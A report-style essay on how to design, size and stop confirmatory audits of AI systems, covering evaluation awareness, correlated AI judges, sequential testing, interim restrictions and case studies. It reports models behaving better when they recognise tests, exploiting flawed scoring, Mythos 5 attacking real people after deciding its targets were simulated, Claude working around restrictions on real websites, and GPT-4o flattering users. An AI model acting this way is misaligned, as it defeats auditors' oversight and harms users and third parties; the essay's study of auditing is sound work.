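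The 96% figure makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It does not show that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

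*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. Investigators used tools that read some of the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of the test had influenced a particular choice. The score passed the threshold for influence in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because an auditor needs to know the size and direction of the effect to correct for it.

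*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. The task tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, and in some runs the prompt included an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

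peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the large drop comes from a single task. The 34% also can't tell us how Fable 5.2 behaves with real users, because the model may have suspected a test even without the added line. But the experiment changed only one line of the prompt, which makes it fairly strong evidence that information about a test can change what this model does.

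Other results in the same post suggest something similar. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a set of tasks designed to tempt it, about a third of Opus 5.5's rate. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task that happened to have flaws in its scoring, the model exploited them. One task is not enough to compare rates, but an auditor who had seen only the first set would have overestimated the model's honesty.

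When a model behaves differently in tests that it recognises, a larger sample of those tests does not correct the error. Suppose that a model takes a shortcut in 34% of real tasks but in only 7% of tasks that it recognises as tests. An auditor who runs 1,000 recognisable tests will probably get a result between 5% and 9%, which is precise but far below the 34% that matters to users.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it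 said an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought that nobody could get hurt. Their advice seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do real damage, as the July incident showed.

Nobody has settled how much of the recent improvement in test results comes from models recognising the tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains it. Both explanations could be true. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

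The number of chromosomes in a placental cell doesn't change just because a doctor is about to take a biopsy. Laboratory culture can distort the sample after the doctor takes it, but technicians can study that effect by comparing cultured and uncultured cells. An auditor can't make the same comparison if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises the auditor's questions.

### A stand-in and a part

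The largest difference between the two fields is that doctors test the placenta as a stand-in for the fetus, while a server is part of the AI system being checked. If a trisomy turns out to be only in the placenta, the fetus probably does not have it. But a fault confined to one server is still a fault of the system, because that server is already giving answers to users.

Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, 5% of them in Spanish. It gives wrong refund advice in 10% of the Spanish conversations and 0.5% of the others. An auditor first checks 50 Spanish conversations and finds five errors. The company objects that this error rate can't be typical, so the auditor checks a random sample of 1,000 from all conversations and finds ten errors, or 1%.

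Both results are correct, so an auditor would be wrong to dismiss the first as a false alarm, as a doctor would after a normal amniocentesis. The chatbot gives wrong advice to 500 Spanish-speaking customers a month and to 475 others. Its overall error rate is just under 1%, so a claim that it errs in fewer than 1% of conversations would be true, even though more than half of the wrong answers go to the 5% of customers who write in Spanish.

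Finding that a fault is confined to one part of an AI system does not cancel the original finding. It is still useful, though for different reasons than in placental testing. The company can use it to decide where to look for the cause and which customers to contact, and may be able to switch off one part instead of the whole service.

The placenta also matters in its own right, so doctors keep monitoring the baby's growth in some pregnancies after a normal amniocentesis, even though the parents no longer face the diagnosis they feared most.

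Some AI checks do use a stand-in, and there the medical reasoning fits much better. In the cybersecurity tests that led to the four incidents, the Claude models ran without the safeguards that come with the released versions. A failure in such a test may be confined to the unprotected version, as a trisomy may be confined to the placenta, and a second test on the released product can show whether ordinary users face the same risk. (The incidents themselves were not confined in this way, because the models reached real systems.)

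A stand-in can also work normally when the real product does not. When Claude Code's performance declined in 2026, the API, which other programs use to send requests directly to the model, was unaffected. An auditor who had tested the API because it was easier to automate would have missed the decline. This resembles the rare pregnancies in which the villi are normal but the fetus has a trisomy.

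Before comparing two results, an auditor needs to know whether the first check examined a copy in a test environment or live conversations with users. If it examined a copy, a clean result from the live service can largely overrule the first result, provided that the second check is sensitive enough and the model does not behave well merely because it recognises the test. If it examined live conversations, a clean result from other conversations can show that the fault is limited, but the customers in the first sample still got the wrong advice.

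## How should a confirmatory audit of an AI system be drawn, sized and stopped?

Suppose a company promises that its customer-service chatbot gives wrong refund advice in no more than 1% of conversations. A first check finds 3 failures in 50, so the auditor decides to draw a second sample. The second check must test the same system for the same fault, but it will be most informative if errors in it have different causes from errors in the first, so the auditor has to change other parts of the check.

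### What to change and what to keep

| Part of the check | Second audit | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version of the system, with its instructions, tools and filters | Same | A new version could explain any difference |
| Definition of a failure, and what counts as one trial | Same | Otherwise the two failure rates are not comparable |
| Requests | New | The first ones may have been unusual |
| Scorer | Different, with people checking some of the scores | The first scorer may have misjudged the answers |
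| Auditor | Different, and unaware of the first result | An earlier verdict influences later ones |
| Route into the system | Several, including the ones customers use | The first check may have reached one faulty server |

Two audits could disagree about a model that had not changed if one counted prompts and the other counted responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output. One example comes from Anthropic's report on an old model, Claude 2. Of 328 prompts, 4 led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report does not give the number of harmful responses.

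New requests should come from real use where possible. Kaur compared two well-known sets of hostile test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Real attacks may look more like the test prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. For refund advice, the company can simply draw requests from its logs of what customers ask.

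If the second audit finds few failures, the auditor won't know whether the new requests, the new scorer or the new route made the difference. It is therefore worth repeating the three failed requests exactly as before, with the original scorer. These repeats can help explain a disagreement between the audits, but they are best kept out of the count because they provide little evidence about the overall failure rate.

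### AI judges make the same mistakes

Auditors often use a language model to score answers because human scoring is slow and expensive. Using another company's model for the second audit provides less independence than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

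A judge model that would have made the same mistake as the model it is scoring marks that mistake as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the scores overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the grader's own company.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. They express the effect of shared errors as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as

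*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4.

A judge can be independent but too inaccurate to improve a panel. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

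A different kind of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted labels. For the chatbot, people could provide those labels. If the AI judge catches every wrong answer but also flags 1% of the good ones, a chatbot that fails 1% of the time will appear to fail about 2% of the time. The judge will flag about ten of 500 answers, few enough for a person to read them all. People should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed.

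### Hiding the first result

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested what happens when an AI auditor sees an earlier verdict. Arslan simulated a supply chain of six companies, each with an AI agent that filed a report on its step. An agent that noticed a problem could name the step it suspected. Arslan then inserted a defect at one step and asked a different model to identify that step.

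When none of the agents had named the right step, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible steps. Arslan then deleted only the clause naming the suspected step from the reports, leaving the agents' observations in place, and the auditor's accuracy rose to 45.2%. The auditor chose one of the agents' suspects in 94% of these cases with the clause and in 3% without it.

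These figures come from a mid-sized auditor and one set of agents, but the effect also appeared with stronger auditors. On reports from the same agents, deleting the wrong suggestion raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 14% to 53%. The effect also appeared when Arslan replaced the supply chain with a software project.

In 7,996 cases with no defect and no complaint from any agent, the auditor accused nobody. When an agent had raised a false alarm, it blamed an innocent company in 34% of cases with one set of agents and 63% with another. A confirmatory audit that follows an alarming first result faces a similar risk, because it also starts from an alarm that may be false.

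When the agents had suggested the right step, deleting the clause containing their suggestion lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. On these figures, hiding the suggestion improves overall accuracy only if the suggestion is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The drop was not clear in the software experiment, and it varied between auditors.

The case for hiding the first result from the second auditor is stronger in a confirmatory audit than this trade-off suggests, because the organisation still has that result and can combine it with the second at the end. If the second auditor has already seen the first result, agreement between the two does little to confirm the first.

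The second auditor does need the system version, the definition of failure and the sampling plan. But a plan that concentrates on the part of the service where the first failures occurred could reveal the first audit's result. Someone else can draw the sample and mix requests from that part with others, so that the person or model scoring the answers can't tell which part was under suspicion.

### How many requests?

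If the chatbot fails exactly 1% of the time, the chance of 3 or more failures in 50 random conversations is 1.4%. For one chatbot checked once, that is fairly strong evidence of a problem. But if an auditor makes 40 such checks, on 40 sound chatbots or on 40 unrelated promises about one chatbot, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.986^40 ≈ 43%.

A fresh sample of 500 can settle most of these cases if, for example, the auditor decides in advance that 11 or more failures will confirm the finding.

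| True failure rate | Chance of 3 or more failures in 50 | Chance of 11 or more failures in 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 8% | 42% |
| 3% | 19% | 89% |
| 4% | 32% | 99% |
| 6% | 58% | over 99.9% |

Each stage by itself would wrongly flag about 1 sound chatbot in 70 or 80. Across 40 sound chatbots, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43% with a single stage, but under 1% if both stages must flag the same chatbot. If the chatbot really fails 6% of the time, as the first check suggested, the second audit will almost certainly confirm the problem. If it fails 2% of the time, it is still breaking the promise, but the second audit will miss this more often than not.

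The middle column of the table also shows that passing the first check is weak evidence that a system is within tolerance. A chatbot that fails 3% of the time, three times the tolerance, would raise the alarm only 19% of the time. The two-stage plan is good at preventing false accusations but poor at finding moderately bad systems, unless the auditor also draws larger samples from some systems that raised no alarm.

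The auditor should apply the threshold to the 500 new conversations alone. The chatbot got a second audit because its first 50 conversations looked bad, so including them would bias the estimated failure rate upwards. The auditor still publishes the first result, so the second audit does not amount to retesting until the system passes.

One failure or none in 500 conversations is good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, because a chatbot with a rate of exactly 1% would do that well only 4% of the time. A result of 2 to 10 failures leaves open whether the company has kept its promise. Even a chatbot with a true rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, would have one failure or none only 29% of the time.

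If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for small *p*. No failures in 50 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and no failures in 300 with a rate of up to about 1%.

For rare harms, the sample needed soon becomes impractically large. Kaur calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of completing a 520-prompt test without a failure. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 prompts. None of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has more than 2,100 prompts.

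Kaur doesn't conclude that clean results are worthless. If the two possible rates of harm are 1% and 0.5% of responses, a clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers those odds by only about a quarter. A company can calculate these changes in the odds before it runs the test.

All these figures apply only if requests are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on others. If *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a template, the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 templates, 25 versions of each and a correlation of 0.1, 500 prompts are equivalent to about 147 independent ones.

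### At random or by part?

A random sample of 500 requests can miss a serious fault. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's traffic goes to a part of the service that fails 20% of the time, and the rest never fails. The overall failure rate is 1%, so 500 random requests will produce about 5 failures, and the audit will almost certainly not confirm the fault. If the auditor instead sends 100 requests to the faulty part, about 20 will fail.

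If the company's promise applies to overall use, the chatbot meets it, and the auditor should sample at random from all use. If the promise applies to each language, region or type of customer, the auditor should sample each separately. The auditor should also sample separately if failures in one part would be especially harmful, or if most failures in the first check came from one part.

An auditor who isn't sure whether to sample at random or from the suspected part can do both. Adding 100 requests from the suspected part to 500 random ones makes the sample 20% larger, and the auditor then has to report the two results separately or weight them correctly. Recording which part handled each request also helps. About 25 of the 500 random requests would go to the faulty part, and an auditor who sorted the results would see that all the failures came from those 25. Sorting doesn't help if the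 auditor can't tell which part handled a request, as when the fault is on one server among many.

Checking every part takes many more requests and a stricter threshold. With 20 parts and 100 requests for each, the auditor needs 2,000 requests. A sound part with a true failure rate of 1% would rarely fail four or more times in 100 requests, but with 20 such parts there is a 31% chance that at least one does. A threshold of five failures lowers that chance to 7% and would still catch a part that fails 20% of the time.

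Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, analyses how much precision an auditor comparing two systems loses by keeping a separate guarantee for each part of the audit. In a simplified case with *J* equally large parts, adding up the separate guarantees to compare the overall averages gives a margin of error at least √*J* times as wide as that from one pooled sample. With ten parts, the auditor would need at least ten times as many tests to match the pooled sample's precision. Hait recommends one pooled sample when only the average matters, and separate guarantees when someone has to report on each part or may later want to weight the parts differently.

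### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A fixed sample of 500 can waste effort. If 11 of the first 60 conversations fail, the threshold has been reached and the other 440 can't change the verdict. Auditors want to look at the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, but each look increases the probability of getting an alarming result by chance.

Suppose an auditor tests a fault-free AI system with a method that has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the auditor tests the accumulated data five times at equal intervals and stops at the first alarm, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. With unlimited tests, a false alarm is eventually certain.

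One solution is to decide in advance how many times to look at the results, and to demand stronger evidence each time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies a method of this kind from clinical trials, which uses the same stricter threshold at every look. With five looks, each one requires a result that chance would produce only about 1.6% of the time. On test results for 206 models that handle images and text, the method saved 80% of the cost of running every test when a margin of error of 2.5 points either way was acceptable.

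This works when the auditor knows beforehand how often to look and what to sample. Auditors searching for faults usually don't, because they try something, see what fails and then decide where to look next.

### Betting against the system

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for audits of this kind. "Anytime-valid" means that the limit on false alarms holds however often the auditor checks the results and whenever the auditor stops. The method treats the audit as a series of bets against the system. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, describes the betting as a game that is fair if the hypothesis being tested is true, so large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis.

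The hypothesis is that the chatbot fails in at most 1% of conversations, and the auditor might bet that it fails in 5%. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and, after each conversation, multiplies it by the probability of the result at a 5% failure rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. A failure multiplies the score by 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96.

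If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95 / 0.99) = 1,

so the auditor can't expect to gain. In a fair game that starts at 1, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who accepts a false-alarm rate of *α* can therefore stop and declare a fault as soon as the score reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for a rate of 5%.

After 3 failures in 50 conversations, the score is 5³ × 0.96^47, or about 18, just short of the threshold of 20. An auditor who had planned in advance to stop at 50 could have declared a fault, since the chance of that result was only 1.4%. Being free to stop at any time therefore means requiring stronger evidence, but it also lets an auditor who hasn't reached 20 carry on. One more failure soon afterwards would raise the score to nearly 90.

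If the chatbot fails 6% of the time, a bet on 5% will reach 20 after perhaps 60 or 70 conversations on average. But if it fails 2% of the time, the same bet tends to lose, even though that rate also exceeds the promised limit. Zhou and colleagues' best method adjusts the bet as results come in. It also spreads the stake over different starting points, in case the auditor needs time to find the fault.

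The full method tests two opposed hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that every sufficiently large group of inputs meets the required standard. In the experiments, a group had to include at least 5% of inputs.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, within a set budget of tests, the auditor's search will settle on groups that fall below the standard.

The system has a fault if the evidence refutes the model's hypothesis, and it passes this audit if the evidence refutes the auditor's hypothesis. The auditor can declare a fault at any time but has to use up the budget before declaring a pass. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can declare a pass sooner, because a search that has found nothing so far might still find a fault later.

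One experiment used simulated systems that answered science questions, some of which did worse on chemistry. An auditor that knew where the fault was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 questions. Auditors with a fixed plan often passed the faulty systems, while a program that used each answer to decide where to look next found the faults much more often. The fixed-plan auditors' passes were correct only in the narrow sense that their own searches had found no fault. They gave little evidence about whether a better search would have found one.

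The other experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing or drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Zhou and colleagues set the standard at 83%, so the system would have passed on its average. The learning auditor had no prior information about which categories were inaccurate, but it concentrated on them and detected the problem with fewer notes than the fixed plans needed.

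A pass proves that a system is sound only if the search would have found any fault that existed. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass and soundness are equivalent if the search is certain to find any fault eventually and the budget grows without limit. No real audit has an unlimited budget. Their experiments also used automated auditors, so how well human searches perform is still an open question.

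Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about red-teaming and suggests how to measure the strength of a search. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, basing each on the last answer, the attempts depend on each other and count as one trial. Suppose such a campaign would provoke a failure from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Finding no failure would then divide the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the figure for acceptable systems were 85% instead, the same result would lower the odds by only a third.

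To estimate the 90%, testers need a system they know is unsafe. For the chatbot, the company could put a wrong refund rule into a test copy and see whether the auditor finds it. If the auditor misses it, a clean result on the real chatbot is weak evidence that it is safe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

### How election officials decide when to stop

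Election officials in several US states check results with a similar method, the risk-limiting audit, described in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026). Officials draw paper ballots at random and compare them with the reported outcome. They continue until the evidence for that outcome is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. If the reported outcome is wrong, the chance that the audit confirms it is no higher than a limit set in advance.

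Texas began its first mandatory audit of this kind in November 2026. The contests it covers include a Senate race won by 12 percentage points (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). The Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) reports a statewide audit with a 5% risk limit.

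The statistics can be the same as in Zhou and colleagues' method, where a betting score has to reach 1/*α*, or 20 when *α* is 0.05. In a two-candidate race with a 12-point margin, each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1.12 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.88. If the reported result is right, the score will reach 20 after about 420 ballots on average. With a margin of 0.2 points, it would take about 1.5 million ballots.

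In very close races, counting every vote can be simpler. Georgia's first risk-limiting audit, after the 2020 presidential election, involved a hand recount of every vote in that race (Scanlan 2020, *Statewide audit results reaffirm Biden winner in Georgia*). Officials can switch to a full count at any time without raising the risk of confirming a wrong outcome (*Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections*, 2021). If the full count gives a different winner, its result replaces the reported one.

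Election audits treat the reported result as unconfirmed until the ballots support it. An auditor could treat the chatbot the same way by betting that its failure rate is well below 1%, for example 0.2%. Each correct answer would then multiply the score by about 1.008, and each failure would divide it by 5. The chatbot would be cleared after 373 conversations without a failure, and each failure would add about 200 more. A fixed plan would need only 299 conversations without a failure, but could not continue if one occurred.

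The auditor can run both bets at once and stop when either score reaches 20. This can resolve many of the results that a fixed sample of 500 would leave inconclusive, because extending the sample doesn't raise either bet's false-alarm rate. But if the true rate is close to 1%, both scores may stay below 20 indefinitely.

An election audit must end eventually because the number of ballots is limited. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to score every stored conversation from a certain month. If the scorers were reliable, that would settle what happened in that month, but the company could change the chatbot the next day. The audit plan should therefore set a maximum sample size and state what an unresolved result will mean. If the company has the burden of proof, an unresolved result should mean that the chatbot has not been cleared.

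In a parliamentary election, a party can form a government if it has won a majority of the seats, even if some of its reported wins are wrong. In Freestone and colleagues' simulations based on India's 2014 election, confirming only the majority took up to almost a thousand times fewer ballots than confirming every seat the party had reportedly won. An AI auditor can likewise save a lot of work by testing only the claim that someone intends to rely on.

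### When the company has updated the model

Sometimes the company has already replaced the version the auditor first tested. A second sample from the new version can show whether it meets the tolerance, but can't confirm or refute the finding about the old one. To find out whether the update helped, the auditor needs to run both versions, if the old one is still available.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines such comparisons with a design in which the old and new versions process the same fresh cases, which nobody has used to train or choose either version. Using the same cases can make the comparison more precise. Suppose the old chatbot fails 15 of 500 requests and the new one fails 8, including 6 that both fail. The old version then fails alone on 9 requests and the new version on 2. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable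 to the new one would occur about 3% of the time. If the 15 and 8 failures came from two separate samples of 500, the figure would be about 10%.

Ceross and Zhu recommend deciding in advance how large a change must be to count. They also warn against choosing a statistical method because it gives more definite answers. They simulated 2,000 audits of whether updates had changed the gap in accuracy between two groups of people. Replacing one standard way of calculating the margin of error with another raised correct definite conclusions from 78 to 376 and wrong ones from 3 to 43, so the share of definite conclusions that were wrong rose from about 4% to 10%. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that the gap had narrowed when it had not.

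A correct finding that the gap has narrowed can still mislead, because the gap also shrinks if the update makes the system worse for the group it used to serve better and changes nothing for the other. Ceross and Zhu therefore ask auditors to report each group's results as well as the difference between them.

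## What should happen to the system before the second result arrives?

A confirmatory audit can take days or weeks, and in the meantime the company has to decide whether customers should keep using the chatbot. It can leave the service unchanged, withdraw it, or restrict part of it.

### Wait, withdraw or restrict

The main reason to wait is that most first alarms may be false. If second checks confirm 13% of them, roughly the rate for mosaic placental results, a company that withdraws its chatbot after each of 100 alarms will deprive customers of a sound service 87 times. A hurried patch can also introduce new faults. A team may also test less often if one bad sample of 50 conversations is enough to take its product offline.

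The argument for withdrawing the system at once is that customers continue to be harmed while the auditors work. The company would lose the most from a restriction and often controls how quickly the audit goes, so a policy of waiting gives it a reason to delay. If the first check used live conversations, some customers have already received wrong advice.

A provisional restriction limits the damage from either mistake. The company could send refund questions to human staff, let the chatbot answer everything else, and restore the full service if the audit finds no fault. But the auditor may need to sample the chatbot's live refund conversations, and the restriction stops them. The auditor then has to use stored conversations or a copy of the old version, and the model may recognise tests on a copy. A restriction with no end date can also become permanent even though nobody has established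 a fault, so the company should decide at the start which result will lift it.

### A rule for interim action

The choice depends on how likely the fault is, how much harm it would do and how much the restriction would cost. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *H* is the harm per day that the restriction would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost per day of the restriction, the company should restrict the system when

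*pH* > *C*.

Suppose *p* is 13%, *H* is 100 and *C* is 5, in units of, say, £1,000. The restriction costs 5 units a day and prevents an expected 13 units of harm, so it is worth imposing even though the alarm is probably false. Over 100 such alarms, each with a ten-day audit, restricting the system every time would cost 5,000 units and prevent an expected 13,000 units of harm.

| Case | *p* | *H* | *C* | *pH* | Decision |
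| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 13% | 100 | 5 | 13 | Restrict |
| Weaker alarm | 4% | 100 | 5 | 4 | Leave running |
| Milder fault | 13% | 30 | 5 | 3.9 | Leave running |
| Costlier restriction | 13% | 100 | 20 | 13 | Leave running |
| Narrower restriction | 13% | 60 | 2 | 7.8 | Restrict |

With the other inputs held at their starting values, the decision changes if *p* falls below 5%, *H* falls below about 38 or *C* rises above 13. The last row describes a restriction that prevents only 60% of the harm but has a low cost. The restriction is the better choice if withdrawing the whole service would cost 20 a day. If withdrawal would cost only 5, it is better than the restriction because its expected gain is 8 a day instead of 5.8.

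The length of the audit affects whether a restriction is worthwhile if the restriction has a one-off cost, but not if harm and cost both build up daily. Suppose that rolling back to an old version and later restoring the new one costs 100 units in total, and that running the old version gains 8 units a day. The rollback is then worthwhile only if the audit takes more than about 12 days. If the audit takes an afternoon, the company may as well leave the new version running until the result arrives.

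The hardest input to estimate is *p*. The 13% comes from placentas, and nobody has decades of follow-up data on alarms about chatbots. But we can estimate *p* roughly for the chatbot that failed 3 of 50 conversations. Suppose a faulty chatbot fails 6% of conversations and a sound one fails 1%. The alarm then multiplies the odds of a fault by about 41, because a faulty chatbot has a 58% chance of triggering it and a sound one has a 1.4% chance. If one chatbot in ten is faulty, *p* is 82%, and if one in a hundred is faulty, *p* is about 30%. Both figures are well above the 5% at which the restriction becomes worthwhile.

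The company can also recalculate *p* as the second audit proceeds. If *p* starts at 13% and the two possible failure rates stay the same, 21 correct conversations in a row would bring it below 5%, and the company could lift the restriction. But the audit should continue, because a faulty chatbot would get through 21 conversations without a failure 27% of the time. Lifting a restriction takes much less evidence than clearing the system, just as imposing one takes less evidence than declaring a fault.

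The rule has two weaknesses. The company usually estimates *C* itself and has a reason to exaggerate it. The rule also adds together harms and costs that fall on different people. A saving of £5,000 for the company doesn't compensate a customer who loses a refund, and some harms, such as an injury to a child, are hard to put in the same units.

### Why doctors wait

English doctors advise some women to wait for a further result before deciding whether to end the pregnancy, because a termination is irreversible, as it was for the couple in the Dublin case. Waiting a few weeks is distressing and can make a later termination harder, but it does not make a trisomy worse.

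A company that rolls back a chatbot can usually restore it the next day. If the alarm was false, the company and its customers lose a few days of the newer version. If the alarm was real and the company waits, more customers get wrong advice each day, and a later rollback can't undo what they have already done with it. The medical reason for waiting is to avoid taking an irreversible step on a first result, so it gives the company little reason to delay a step it can reverse.

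The contrast is weaker when people depend on the system. Switching a service back on can't undo the harm to users who needed it while it was off. That harm may also be greatest at the start, before users have found a substitute. If hospital staff use a system to check drug doses, for example, suddenly withdrawing it could do more harm than a modest rise in its error rate. Going back to an older version that staff already know may then be safer than switching the system off.

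Open model weights (the files of numbers that make up a model, which anyone can download and run once they are released) almost reverse the contrast. The company can remove the files from its website, but it can't retrieve the copies. If 90% of use has moved to other people's computers, restricting the company's own service prevents at most 10% of the harm. In the starting case, *pH* would fall from 13 to 1.3, well below the cost of 5. Release is the irreversible step here, so an alarm during testing is a strong reason to delay it until a second check is complete. The delay makes researchers and businesses wait for a model that may be sound, but the company can still release it later.

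### GPT-4o: unease against good metrics

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before OpenAI released the update, the formal evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

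The user trial was also a less independent check than it appeared. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial's measures included the same kind of ratings. If users sometimes reward agreeable answers, training on their ratings can make the model more agreeable, and this will then count as an improvement in the trial. The expert testers used a different standard, so their unease deserved more weight than a simple count of favourable and unfavourable checks would give it.

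The interim rule also supported a delay. Users already had the previous version, so waiting a week would only have postponed any improvements in the update by a week. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, but it had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, and could have used the week to build a test. Even a fairly low probability of a serious fault would have justified the delay.

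This is easier to see in hindsight. Companies publish long explanations of releases that go wrong, but seldom write about those where testers felt uneasy and nothing went wrong. One case can't show how often such unease is justified. If testers objected to nearly every update, delaying each one would become expensive, and their objections would predict little.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Changing the prompt first was a sensible provisional step, since even a reversible action may take a day to complete.

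OpenAI then promised to block releases when indirect measurements or testers' judgements suggest behaviour problems, even if user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers test some updates early and give feedback. This would also be a provisional restriction, because it would limit how many people a fault could reach while the company collected more evidence.

### Anthropic: a cheap and broad suspension

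On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

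There was little doubt that a fault existed, because the actions had already happened. It was less clear how often they would recur and how serious the next one might be. Customers lost nothing from the suspension, so each day of it probably did little harm, and even a small chance of a damaging action could justify it. Applying the suspension to every internal evaluation also made sense while the company did not know which ones were risky.

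Suspending live internet access made the evaluations less realistic. Without it, a model may be more likely to recognise that it is being tested, and evaluators can't observe how it would treat real websites. A long suspension could therefore make it harder to find out whether the fault has gone. The suspension also applied only to evaluations, although some of the unintended actions had happened during ordinary internal use.

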